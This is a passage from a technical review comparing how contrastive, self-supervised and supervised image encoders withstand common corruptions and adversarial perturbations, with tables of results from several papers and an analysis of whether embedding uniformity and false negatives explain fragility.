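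In *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained their own ResNet-50 networks and reported raw error rates on ImageNet-C. The table shows these as accuracy and adds the losses. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for supervised classifiers.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Points lost | Share lost |
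|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with labels | 76.6% | 39.2% | 37.4 | 49% |
| MoCo v2, without labels | 66.1% | 31.1% | 34.9 | 53% |
| Contrastive, with labels | 77.3% | 45.8% | 31.6 | 41% |
| Cross-entropy and MoCo v2 combined | 77.5% | 45.7% | 31.7 | 41% |

The encoder trained without labels was the least accurate on corrupted photographs. Its accuracy fell by fewer percentage points than the cross-entropy network's but by a larger proportion, so which of the two seems more robust depends on whether the drop is measured in absolute or relative terms.

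Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023), in *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, compared six methods that train encoders without labels. They froze each ResNet-50 encoder, trained a linear classifier on top and tested it on 19 corruptions, the usual 15 plus four extra. SwAV had the lowest average error (70.5%) and SimCLR the highest (76.0%). The differences were clearest at low severity and almost disappeared at the highest, where many pictures are hard even for people to recognise.

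The supervised ResNet-50 in their results table looks worse than all six because its score, 76.7, appears to be on a different scale. It is the mCE from Hendrycks and Dietterich, which is measured relative to AlexNet, while the other figures seem to be raw error rates. Islam and colleagues trained a cross-entropy network whose raw error rate was 60.8%. The two papers used different sets of corruptions, so the comparison is rough, but the supervised network probably did much better than the six.

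Even the ranking of the six encoders depends on the measure. SimCLR had the highest clean error, 33.1%, and corruption raised its error by about 43 points, compared with about 46 for BYOL. SwAV lost 58% of its clean accuracy, and the other five lost between 62% and 65%.

### Contrastive training with labels

Contrastive training can also use labels. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) treat all photographs of a class as positives, which removes the false negatives. This gave a lower mCE than cross-entropy, at 67.2 against 68.6 for ResNet-50 and 50.6 against 52.4 for ResNet-200. Relative mCE was also lower, by 1.6 and 2.6 points respectively.

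These gains are consistent but small, and other choices made a bigger difference. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-200 lowered the mCE by more than 16 points with either loss. Khosla and colleagues also trained a cross-entropy ResNet-50 whose mCE was 8.1 points lower than that of the cross-entropy ResNet-50 in the original ImageNet-C paper, most likely because they used stronger augmentation.

Augmentation may also explain why Islam and colleagues found a much larger advantage for contrastive training with labels, 6.6 points of raw error. They trained their cross-entropy network with only the standard supervised augmentations, but when they combined cross-entropy with the MoCo v2 loss, they used MoCo's stronger augmentations for both losses. They also trained a cross-entropy network with added colour changes, greyscale and blur, but did not include it in their ImageNet-C comparison, so it is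 unclear how much of the 6.6 points comes from the contrastive loss.

### The opposite result with other corruptions

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* used very different corruptions. Gamma distortion replaces each pixel value *v* with 255 × (*v*/255)^γ. A mid-grey pixel of 128 becomes 222 (pale grey) at γ = 0.2 and 8 (almost black) at γ = 5. Patch shuffling cuts the image into squares and either rearranges the squares or scrambles the pixels inside each one. These changes are large and not random noise, because the same γ or the same rearrangement applies to every image.

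Encoders trained on clean ImageNet photographs were frozen and tested on five other datasets with a nearest-neighbour classifier. On average across two gamma settings and four kinds of shuffling, two supervised ResNet-50 encoders lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their clean accuracy, while nine encoders trained without labels lost between 32.8% and 36.5%.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table shows the share of accuracy that some of the encoders lost. The last two datasets cover car models and aircraft types.

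| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Cars | Aircraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, model a | 31.5% | 45.3% | 31.0% | 51.2% | 39.9% | 39.8% |
| Supervised, model b | 32.1% | 47.2% | 31.9% | 53.2% | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SimCLR v2 | 31.5% | 45.4% | 30.8% | 43.0% | 31.7% | 36.5% |
| MoCo v2, model b | 31.3% | 45.2% | 31.0% | 39.7% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| Barlow Twins | 26.7% | 39.8% | 29.7% | 43.0% | 34.4% | 34.7% |
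| SwAV, model a | 27.0% | 39.8% | 28.3% | 40.6% | 33.9% | 33.9% |

SimCLR v2 and this MoCo v2 model, which both train on the InfoNCE loss, practically tie with the first supervised encoder on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Their whole lead comes from cars and aircraft, where they were less accurate on clean images. On cars, the supervised encoder's accuracy fell from 26.8% on clean images to an average of 13.1% on corrupted ones, while SimCLR's fell from 17.7% to 10.1%. The supervised encoder lost a larger share of its accuracy but was still more accurate on corrupted cars.

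Barlow Twins has a more convincing lead over the supervised encoder. On CIFAR-10, it was less accurate on clean images (83.8% against 86.4%) but more accurate on corrupted ones (an average of 61.4% against 59.2%). Another MoCo v2 model also lost only 28.1% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was 81.4%, and its accuracy on corrupted images was slightly below the supervised encoder's. The paper warns that relative drops become unreliable when clean accuracies differ too much. It therefore includes some models with similar accuracy on ImageNet, but their accuracies on cars still differed.

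### Were the reference images corrupted too?

If the classifier's stored reference images are clean, high accuracy on corrupted test images means that the test images' embeddings still lie near those of clean images of the right class. If the reference images are corrupted in the same way, high accuracy means only that the embeddings of corrupted images of the same class lie near one another.

In this experiment, the references were almost certainly corrupted along with the test images. The paper describes applying one fixed transformation to the entire dataset, although the caption of its main results mentions only corrupted test sets. The results also suggest this. Barlow Twins' accuracy on aircraft rose from 39.2% to 43.1% at γ = 0.2, which would be surprising if washed-out test images had to match ordinary references. In a version of the test with fine-tuning, the supervised network reached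 72% on CIFAR-10 images whose pixels had been scrambled within 8-by-8 blocks, which it could hardly have done without training on scrambled images.

The test therefore gives little evidence about whether an encoder places a corrupted image near its clean version. An encoder could move every darkened photograph to a distant part of the latent space and lose no accuracy, if it arranged them there as it had arranged the clean photographs. The experiment does show that encoders trained without labels, especially Barlow Twins and SwAV, kept more of the information needed to tell classes apart.

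### When the training images are corrupted

The same paper also tested the effect of corrupting the pre-training images. On ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 lost an average of 28.0% of its accuracy over eight gamma and shuffling settings, while supervised training lost 6.65%. On CIFAR-10, four methods that don't use labels lost between 20.3% and 25.2%, while supervised training lost 16.7%.

The reason seems to be that shuffling conflicts with cropping. Crops of an ordinary photograph still look like photographs, but crops of a shuffled one cut through the rearranged squares and no longer share a layout. Contrastive training depends on crops to make its positive pairs, while supervised training can work without them. When images were cropped before shuffling instead of after, MoCo's losses on CIFAR-10 fell from 15–28% to 2–11%. Supervised training with the same order lost 3–13%.

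This result concerns learning from damaged data, so it does not contradict the first experiment, in which the encoders had learned from clean photographs. It also shows how much contrastive training depends on suitable augmentations.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The choice of classes favours supervised networks on ImageNet-C. A supervised ResNet-50 is tested on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes it learned from more than a million labels. The other experiment used labels for cars and aircraft types, and none of the encoders had been trained on labels of that kind. The classifiers were also trained differently. On ImageNet-C they are trained on clean photographs and tested on corrupted ones, so it is the better test of whether embeddings stay where a classifier can still label them correctly.

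Training augmentations partly explain which corruptions an encoder tolerates in each test. By the alignment argument, an encoder should be most robust to corruptions that resemble those augmentations. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that SimCLR showed low sensitivity only to changes in brightness and contrast, both of which it varies during training. Chhipa and colleagues found that SimCLR was the worst of six methods overall but did better than Barlow Twins, BYOL and SimSiam when contrast changed.

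The gamma and shuffling results also fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR v2 lost 7.3% of its accuracy when the images were brightened with γ = 0.2, and the supervised encoder lost 11.7%. When the smallest squares were rearranged, SimCLR lost 46.6% and the supervised encoder lost 42.6%. Gamma distortion was not one of SimCLR's augmentations, but it changes brightness much as they do, while nothing in SimCLR's training resembles a rearranged picture. The tie between the two encoders on CIFAR-10 therefore combines an advantage for SimCLR on changes that resemble its augmentations with a disadvantage on changes that don't.

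Blur fits less well, because SimCLR sometimes blurs its training crops, yet blur was not among the exceptions that Gupta and colleagues reported. In tests by Chhipa and colleagues, SimCLR's error was 77% under Gaussian blur and 76% under Gaussian noise. This comparison is only suggestive, since the severity levels of different corruptions are not calibrated against each other. Robustness to one type of blur may also fail to carry over to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a network on one type was not enough to make it robust to the rest.

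The training recipe can affect robustness more than the use of labels does. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* also tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. At γ = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, one supervised transformer lost 24.2% of its accuracy. DeiT, a supervised transformer trained with much heavier augmentation, lost 4.9%, close to the 4.4% lost by the contrastive MoCo v3 and the 4.0% lost by DINO. If the first supervised transformer had been the only baseline, contrastive training would have appeared to reduce the accuracy loss more than fivefold.

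### Encoders from 2025 and 2026

The most widely used image-only encoders now come from the DINO family, which are trained to match different crops of an image without negatives. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a 7-billion-parameter model and compared it with other frozen encoders, each with a linear classifier trained on clean ImageNet photographs.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Error score on ImageNet-C |
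|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 31.2 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 |

All four scores are far below those of the supervised ResNet-50, which had an mCE of 76.7 and a raw error rate of about 61%. DINOv3 beat every image–text model in the comparison, including SigLIP 2, which was slightly more accurate on clean photographs but scored 30.0 on ImageNet-C. Clean accuracy therefore does not fully explain robustness to corruptions.

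Matching crops cannot be the whole explanation either, because Web-DINO learns in a similar way and also has 7 billion parameters, yet its error score is more than 11 points higher than DINOv3's. The two models also differ in their training data and many details of the recipe. The comparison includes three very large supervised transformers but gives no ImageNet-C scores for them, so it does not show whether training without labels helps at this scale.

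*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) uses DINOv3 to find manipulated regions in photographs. The method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.907 to 0.892 under the strongest Gaussian noise tested. However, the encoder was not frozen, because the method trains small additions to the encoder's weights on the detection task.

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that a detector built on DINOv3 withstands compression, downscaling, noise and blur better than its competitors. The paper suggests that this robustness comes from DINOv3's training, which matches crops and uses augmentations that include scaling and blur. That explanation is plausible for scaling and blur but does not directly account for noise. The competing detectors also rely on fine pixel patterns that all four changes destroy, so they are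 easy to outperform in this comparison.

Frozen encoders do not always handle corrupted images well enough. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes self-supervised features as more robust to distribution shift than supervised ones, but still trains the encoder further to cope with corruption.

Two recent papers measure how far embeddings move when images are corrupted, which accuracy does not measure. *Align & Invert* (2025) took 100 ImageNet photographs, blurred them or reduced their resolution, and compared DINOv2's features for each patch with those from the clean version. The features stayed similar even when the pictures looked badly degraded. The test did not include random noise.

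Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. They tested two DINOv2 models and four versions of the image–text model CLIP under nine changes, including Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and several kinds of blur. For each photograph and type of change, they computed embeddings at five evenly spaced strengths and found the smallest ball that contains them all. Its radius *r* is 0 if the embedding doesn't change and at most 1. Because the clean photograph is one of the versions, the embedding farthest from the clean one is between *r* and 2*r* away from it.

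Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are generally not robust and often give divergent embeddings for versions of the same photograph. However, the radius depends on the most extreme versions, so it can be large even if mild noise hardly moves the embedding. They also do not divide the radius by the distance between embeddings of unrelated photographs, so comparing radii across models can be misleading when one model spreads its embeddings more widely than another.

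Liu and colleagues also found that, among CLIP models of similar size, transformers had smaller radii than ResNets under every change and on all three datasets. Chhipa and colleagues had likewise found that DINO made fewer errors with a transformer than with a ResNet-50 under every corruption. The design of the network thus affects robustness even when the training method stays the same. In Liu and colleagues' tests, average accuracy on corrupted images fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so for these models the radius is a useful predictor of how much accuracy a classifier will lose.

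## How do contrastive encoders fare against adversarial perturbations?

If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, ordinary encoders lose all or nearly all of their accuracy, whether or not they were trained with labels. Training methods differ in robustness mainly when the changes are about 1/255 or less. In that range, SimCLR is usually more fragile than a supervised network of the same design. Some other contrastive encoders are not, and training details can affect robustness as much as the choice of loss.

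### How researchers attack an encoder

An attack needs a size limit and a search method. The limit usually applies either to the change in each pixel value or to the length of the whole change. The most common search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Petrov and Kwiatkowska used to push embeddings away from their clean positions. Most studies instead put a linear classifier on the frozen encoder and attack the two together. Starting from an image *x*₀ whose correct class is *y*, each step computes

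*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[ *x*ₜ + α sign(∇ loss(*x*ₜ, *y*)) ].

The gradient ∇ measures how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel value, α is the step size, and Π keeps the total change within the limit.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the largest permitted size, so it needs little compute but misses many harmful changes. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a SimCLR encoder had 26.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a limit of 8/255, but 0% under PGD with the same limit.

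Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. To make evaluation more reliable, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings for every model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and one tries random changes using only the classifier's scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

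Even AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a model that behaves randomly. Yagoda and colleagues trained a classifier on a frozen diffusion model (an image generator) that adds fresh noise every time it runs, and reported 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an attack that accounts for this randomness could reduce the figure to 17.3%.

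### Why an encoder can pass a noise test and fail an attack

A noise test measures the average effect of perturbations, while an attack searches for the largest effect. Fawzi extends the √*d* rule to gently curved decision boundaries. Under this rule, random noise must be about 55 times as long as the shortest harmful change to a CIFAR photograph to do the same harm. If that change has a length of 0.22, or about one brightness step per pixel value, the noise would need a standard deviation of roughly 55 brightness steps, which would cover the picture in heavy grain.

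Limiting the attacker to a randomly chosen 1% of directions makes the shortest harmful change only about ten times longer.

DINOv2 also withstands everyday distortions much better than attacks. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, froze a small DINOv2 encoder and trained a classifier on it to recognise objects in photographs. Its accuracy was 96.3% on clean photographs, 94.5% after heavy blur, 95.8% after JPEG compression and 95.3% after doubling the brightness. An attack that typically changed each pixel value by about 2.5 brightness steps reduced accuracy to 0%.

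### Matched training on small photographs

To isolate the effect of the training method, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 passes through the data and averaged the results over five runs. They used the same augmentations for all networks, except for weaker colour changes in those trained with cross-entropy. The table shows the networks' accuracy under three attacks.

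| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, length 0.25 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy, with labels | 95.4% | 29.6% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive, with labels | 95.5% | 38.8% | 18.4% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive, without labels | 92.7% | 26.8% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy, with labels | 74.9% | 14.3% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
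| CIFAR-100 | Contrastive, with labels | 76.3% | 12.6% | 9.2% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Contrastive, without labels | 68.9% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 8.7% |

The encoder trained without labels did worst in every column. The two contrastive encoders are the most closely matched, because they had the same augmentations and a similar loss. On CIFAR-10, the one trained with labels was 10.6 percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack, so contrasting pairs does not by itself make an encoder unusually fragile. Gupta and colleagues attribute the other encoder's lower robustness to the uniformity of the embeddings and the false negatives that arise without labels.

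Gupta and colleagues again rank networks by the share of clean accuracy they lost, which complicates the comparison. On CIFAR-10, ranking them by percentage points lost gives the same order. Under AutoAttack, the encoder trained without labels lost 79.0 points, the cross-entropy network 76.8 and the contrastive encoder trained with labels 71.2. On CIFAR-100, however, the encoder trained without labels lost the fewest points (60.2, against 61.3 and 64.4 for the other two) but the largest share of its clean accuracy.

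The exact figures also depend on details of the attack. Elsewhere in the paper, two encoders with clean accuracies of 95.5% and 92.7% have accuracies of 24.8% and 17.1% under PGD with a length of 0.25, compared with 18.4% and 8.3% in the table. The first encoder is more accurate in both cases, but the gap is larger in the table.

Both supervised and self-supervised networks scored 0% under PGD and AutoAttack at the more common limit of 8/255. This is hard to reconcile with the "natural robustness" to attacks that Pang and colleagues attribute to contrastive training.

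### ImageNet encoders and video

Gupta and colleagues also attacked ready-made encoders trained on ImageNet. ViT-B is a vision transformer.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.7% | 28.2% | 0.7% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 69.0% | 10.9% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 75.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% | 10.8% |
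| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 74.6% | 32.6% | 1.9% | 17.3% |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 81.1% | 59.6% | 27.5% | 47.0% |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 39.9% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
| ViT-B | DINO | 78.0% | 58.0% | 14.1% | 51.5% |

A change of 0.25/255 is a quarter of a brightness step, too small to store in an ordinary image file. These columns therefore measure the encoders' sensitivity to tiny changes more than their robustness to a practical attack. With changes of up to one full brightness step (1/255), PGD reduced the accuracy of all four ResNets to less than 2%.

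SimCLR and MoCo v3, which push negatives apart, did much worse than supervised networks of the same design. BYOL and DINO don't use negatives. BYOL did slightly better than the supervised ResNet, and DINO beat the supervised transformer under AutoAttack but not under PGD. Gupta and colleagues take this as support for their view that negatives cause the fragility.

But BYOL and DINO are imperfect controls because they also differ from SimCLR in having a slowly updated second network, and BYOL has an extra predictor. Gupta and colleagues downloaded pretrained encoders, so training length and augmentations vary as well. The supervised transformer's lead could also depend on its training recipe, since supervised transformers trained with different recipes performed very differently on brightened images.

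Gupta and colleagues trained 18-layer networks to recognise human actions in video, using two contrastive methods, TCLR and CVRL. Their results avoid one of these problems, because the contrastive encoders were more accurate than the supervised one on clean clips.

| Training | UCF101, clean | UCF101, AutoAttack at 1/255 | HMDB51, clean | HMDB51, AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 59.4% | 12.6% | 24.8% | 6.2% |
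| TCLR | 75.5% | 4.0% | 47.6% | 2.0% |
| CVRL | 60.2% | 3.7% | 35.2% | 1.7% |

On UCF101, the supervised network was more than three times as accurate as CVRL under attack. Lower clean accuracy cannot explain that gap, because the two networks were within one point of each other on clean inputs.

### The opposite conclusion from similar encoders

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, conclude that encoders trained without labels are generally more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet. They ran 34 attacks on ready-made ResNet-50 encoders. Of these, 18 give each image its own perturbation, and the other 16, called universal attacks, add the same perturbation to every image.

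| Training | Clean | FGSM, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | Average of 34 attacks | Share lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1% | 38.8% | 0.37% | 34.5% | 55% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 24.3% | 0.25% | 32.1% | 53% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.18% | 32.6% | 57% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.18% | 34.2% | 55% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 39.4% | 0.65% | 38.9% | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 42.4% | 1.48% | 36.5% | 49% |
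| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 42.7% | 1.06% | 40.5% | 46% |

The FGSM results are close for the encoders that appear in both papers. SimCLR kept 24.3% and BYOL kept 39.4% in both, while the supervised network kept 38.2% in one and 38.8% in the other. The papers reach opposite conclusions mostly because they include different encoders and summarise the attacks differently.

An average over attacks is a poor measure of worst-case robustness, because an attacker can use the strongest one. Some of the 34 attacks barely work. Changing a single pixel, for example, left SimCLR at 66.5% accuracy, while another attack reduced every encoder to 0%. SimCLR's small advantage in the last column comes from the universal attacks. When each image got its own perturbation, SimCLR lost slightly more of its accuracy (61%) than the supervised network did (59%).

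Some of the attacks were also weak. At 0.25/255, SimCLR kept 26.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 26.8% under 40-step PGD, both higher than the 24.3% it kept under single-step FGSM. The 40-step PGD that Gupta and colleagues used reduced its accuracy to 10.9%. Çağatan and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

Their results still weaken the explanation based on negatives. With a ResNet-50, MoCo v3, which uses negatives, kept 42.7% under FGSM, while DINO, which uses none, kept 24.7%. Gupta and colleagues had found the reverse order with transformers. Three versions of MoCo also differed widely, though all were trained with InfoNCE. On average over the attacks, the first lost 71% of its accuracy, the second 52% and the third 46%. Çağatan and colleagues credit the later versions' projection and prediction heads, but the versions also differ in other ways, including their augmentations and batch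 sizes.

The robustness ranking changes again on other datasets. When Çağatan and colleagues trained linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 on the frozen ImageNet encoders, the supervised encoder was the most robust under FGSM at 0.25/255. Its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 42.8%, while SimCLR's fell from 91.0% to 37.9% and SwAV's from 93.9% to 19.4%. When they fine-tuned the whole network, SwAV became the most robust of the eight encoders, losing 17% of its accuracy compared with 35% for the supervised encoder.

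### How far the representations move

Çağatan and colleagues measured how far FGSM moved the backbone's output embeddings, which accuracy under attack does not show, and compared this with how far it moved the classifier's scores. On ImageNet, the ratio of score movement to embedding movement was 3.0 for the supervised network, 7.7 for SimCLR and 17.4 for SwAV, so the linear classifier may account for some of the fragility. But the ratio also depends on scale. If a backbone's outputs are small, its classifier needs large weights, and the ratio rises even if the encoder is no more sensitive.

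Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, compared the representations of clean and attacked images layer by layer. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a contrastive loss, a contrastive loss with labels, and ordinary supervision. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of images is arranged in two representations and equals 1 if the arrangements match. With all three methods, clean and attacked representations differed substantially, most near the end of the network. Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, made the two representations much more alike.

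CKA would still be 1 if an attack moved every embedding by the same amount in the same direction, so it does not measure displacement. A low value shows that the attack rearranged the images relative to one another, which is arguably worse for nearest-neighbour search than a common shift.

Ghofrani and colleagues also found that contrastive training without labels gave the least robust accuracy. When they attacked only the encoder, with perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.3% to 19.6% without labels and from 93.6% to 30.3% with them. On CIFAR-100, the two encoders kept similar shares of their clean accuracy, about 9% and 11%. The encoder trained without labels was much less accurate before the attack, possibly because training lasted only 200 passes through the data, a fifth as long as in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues.

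In more recent encoders, small perturbations can displace embeddings far enough to remove most of a linear classifier's accuracy. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on DINO and DINOv2 transformers fitted with linear classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Clean accuracy was between 76% and 99%, and PGD at 8/255 reduced it to 0% in every case. A second attack used no knowledge of the classifier and only pushed the embedding as far as possible from its clean position. It left at most 6% accuracy, except for one DINOv2 encoder that kept 20% on STL-10.

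In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) measured how much attacks changed the direction of features from eight versions of DINOv2. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked features was between 0.01 and 0.12. For features scaled to length 1, that is a distance of 1.33 to 1.41, about the same as between two features at a right angle. A separate attack on the classifier reduced ImageNet accuracy from 80–86% to below 1%. Some encoders' features are not centred on zero, so unrelated photographs have a positive similarity. If that is true of DINOv2, an attacked photograph could end up farther from its clean version than an unrelated photograph is.

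Attacks can also change an image's nearest neighbours. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer and colleagues used DINOv2 to search for photographs of the same building. On the easiest version of the task, an attack on the features lowered mean average precision from 82.1 to 0.6 for the smallest encoder and from 85.2 to 7.4 for the largest. The DINOv2 experiments show that these encoders are not robust in the worst case, but they include no matched supervised encoder, so they don't show whether training without labels causes this weakness.

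Such attacks normally require access to the encoder's weights, which are public for DINOv2. In the same paper, perturbations computed for one encoder rarely worked on another, and resizing or flipping the image could make them ineffective. Full fine-tuning also reduced their effect. Under an attack computed on the original DINOv2, a fully fine-tuned copy had 92.4% accuracy on ten easy ImageNet classes, while a copy adapted by training only small additions to its weights fell to 10.4%. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, warn that attacks computed on a public encoder can remain effective after users tune the model on their own data.

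## Does uniformity itself add to robustness or take from it?

The effect of uniformity depends on the noise. Spreading embeddings evenly seems to help an encoder cope with strong, structured changes, but it can bring embeddings closer to class boundaries, where small attacks succeed. Few experiments test either effect, and none varies uniformity alone.

### How false negatives could make an encoder fragile

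Gupta and colleagues blame uniformity for the weakness of SimCLR encoders under attack. Their argument has three steps:

- SimCLR treats other photographs of the same class as negatives, so training pushes every photograph away from every other. This spreads out single photographs evenly, and not just classes.
- Classes are then poorly separated, because two photographs of one class lie almost as far apart as two photographs of different classes.
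- Poor separation leaves many embeddings close to a class boundary, so a small perturbation can push them across it.

Contrastive training with labels has no false negatives. On CIFAR-10, an encoder trained with labels placed photographs of different classes 1.98 times as far apart, on average, as photographs of the same class. The ratio was 1.19 for an encoder trained without labels.

Gupta and colleagues derive the poor separation by dividing the surface area *A* of the hypersphere among *C* classes and *N* photographs. They take the distance from a class centre to its boundary to be proportional to *A*/*C*, and the distance between photographs of one class to be about *A*/*N*. But distance isn't proportional to area. With 50,000 photographs in ten classes, each class has 5,000 times the area allotted to a single photograph. In 128 dimensions, the width of a region grows only with the 127th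 root of its area, so the class is about 1.07 times as wide. In addition, *A*/*N* describes the spacing of nearest neighbours, while the measured ratio uses average distances.

A different calculation supports their conclusion. Suppose embeddings cover the hypersphere in 128 dimensions evenly, and one class fills a tenth of the area in the most compact shape possible, a round cap. Two random members of the class have an average cosine similarity of only 0.024. They are about 1.40 apart, compared with 1.42 for photographs of different classes, a ratio of 1.01. The average member is only about 0.04 from the edge of the cap. If training instead gathered each of the ten classes at a single point and spaced these points as widely as possible, the points would be 1.49 apart, with a margin of about 0.75.

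The small margin matters much more under attack than under random noise. A displacement of 0.04 is enough to cross the boundary if it points straight at it. A random displacement typically has only about one eleventh of its length in that direction, so it would need a length of about 0.5 to cross. SimCLR's measured ratio of 1.19 shows that its classes cluster to some extent, so its real margins are probably larger than 0.04.

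A larger margin in the latent space means more robustness to pixel changes only if the two encoders being compared respond equally strongly to those changes. If one encoder has ten times the margin of the other and is also ten times as sensitive, both withstand the same perturbations. Tight, widely separated classes may even require a more sensitive encoder, because embeddings have to move further to get from one class to another. Gupta and colleagues reason that deep classifiers are smooth, so an image that withstands larger pixel changes must lie further from the boundary in the latent space. Their argument depends on the converse, that an image further from the boundary withstands larger pixel changes.

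Comparisons between training methods give mixed support. BYOL spreads embeddings less evenly than SimCLR and is more robust to attack, as the argument predicts. SwAV has no negatives, but it also promotes an even spread by dividing photographs equally among its clusters, and it is about as fragile as SimCLR. Barlow Twins is the exception, because Fang and colleagues found its embeddings more evenly spread than SimCLR's, yet Çağatan and colleagues found it more robust to attack. This evidence is indirect because the uniformity values come from CIFAR-10 and the attack results from ImageNet.

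### Removing likely false negatives

Gupta and colleagues also tested their explanation by removing likely false negatives from training. They had no labels to identify these, so they removed negatives whose cosine similarity to the current crop exceeded a threshold. Similarities are unreliable early in training, so the best version started with a threshold of 0.99 and lowered it to 0.7.

The table compares this method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of two earlier methods. False negative cancellation (FNC) uses a fixed threshold and also removes a set number of the most similar negatives. Incremental false negative detection (IFND) clusters the embeddings and treats each cluster as one class.

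| Training | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% | 4.3% |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9% | 28.6% | 14.7% | 6.6% |
| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1% | 29.2% | 15.1% | 7.1% |
| SimCLR, fixed threshold of 0.9 | 93.1% | 30.1% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| SimCLR, threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 | 93.5% | 33.6% | 19.3% | 8.7% |
| Contrastive, with labels | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

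The falling threshold raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half of the gap to contrastive training with labels. This is the best evidence that pushing similar photographs apart makes SimCLR more fragile.

This result is weaker evidence that false negatives are the reason. FNC and IFND also remove false negatives and improved clean accuracy more, but they raised accuracy under the same attack by only 1.0 and 1.4 points. If robustness depended mainly on keeping classes together, these methods should have done at least as well as the falling threshold.

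Methods of this kind also make many mistakes. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), which introduced FNC, identified false negatives on ImageNet with an accuracy of only about 40%. A similarity threshold therefore also removes photographs of other classes that look alike from the negatives. This weakens the repulsion between close neighbours of any class, much as a higher temperature does, and that alone might account for the gain.

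The paper is also unclear about what happens to the removed photographs. Its formula places them among the positives, but its text says that using them as positives harms robustness and that the method avoids doing so. If training did pull them closer, the gain would not come from removal alone.

A cleaner test would use the true labels only to remove false negatives. Contrastive training with labels also turns them into positives. Labels can also help without removing false negatives. Ghofrani and colleagues found that adding a supervised loss to the ordinary contrastive loss improved accuracy under attack, even though the contrastive part still contained false negatives.

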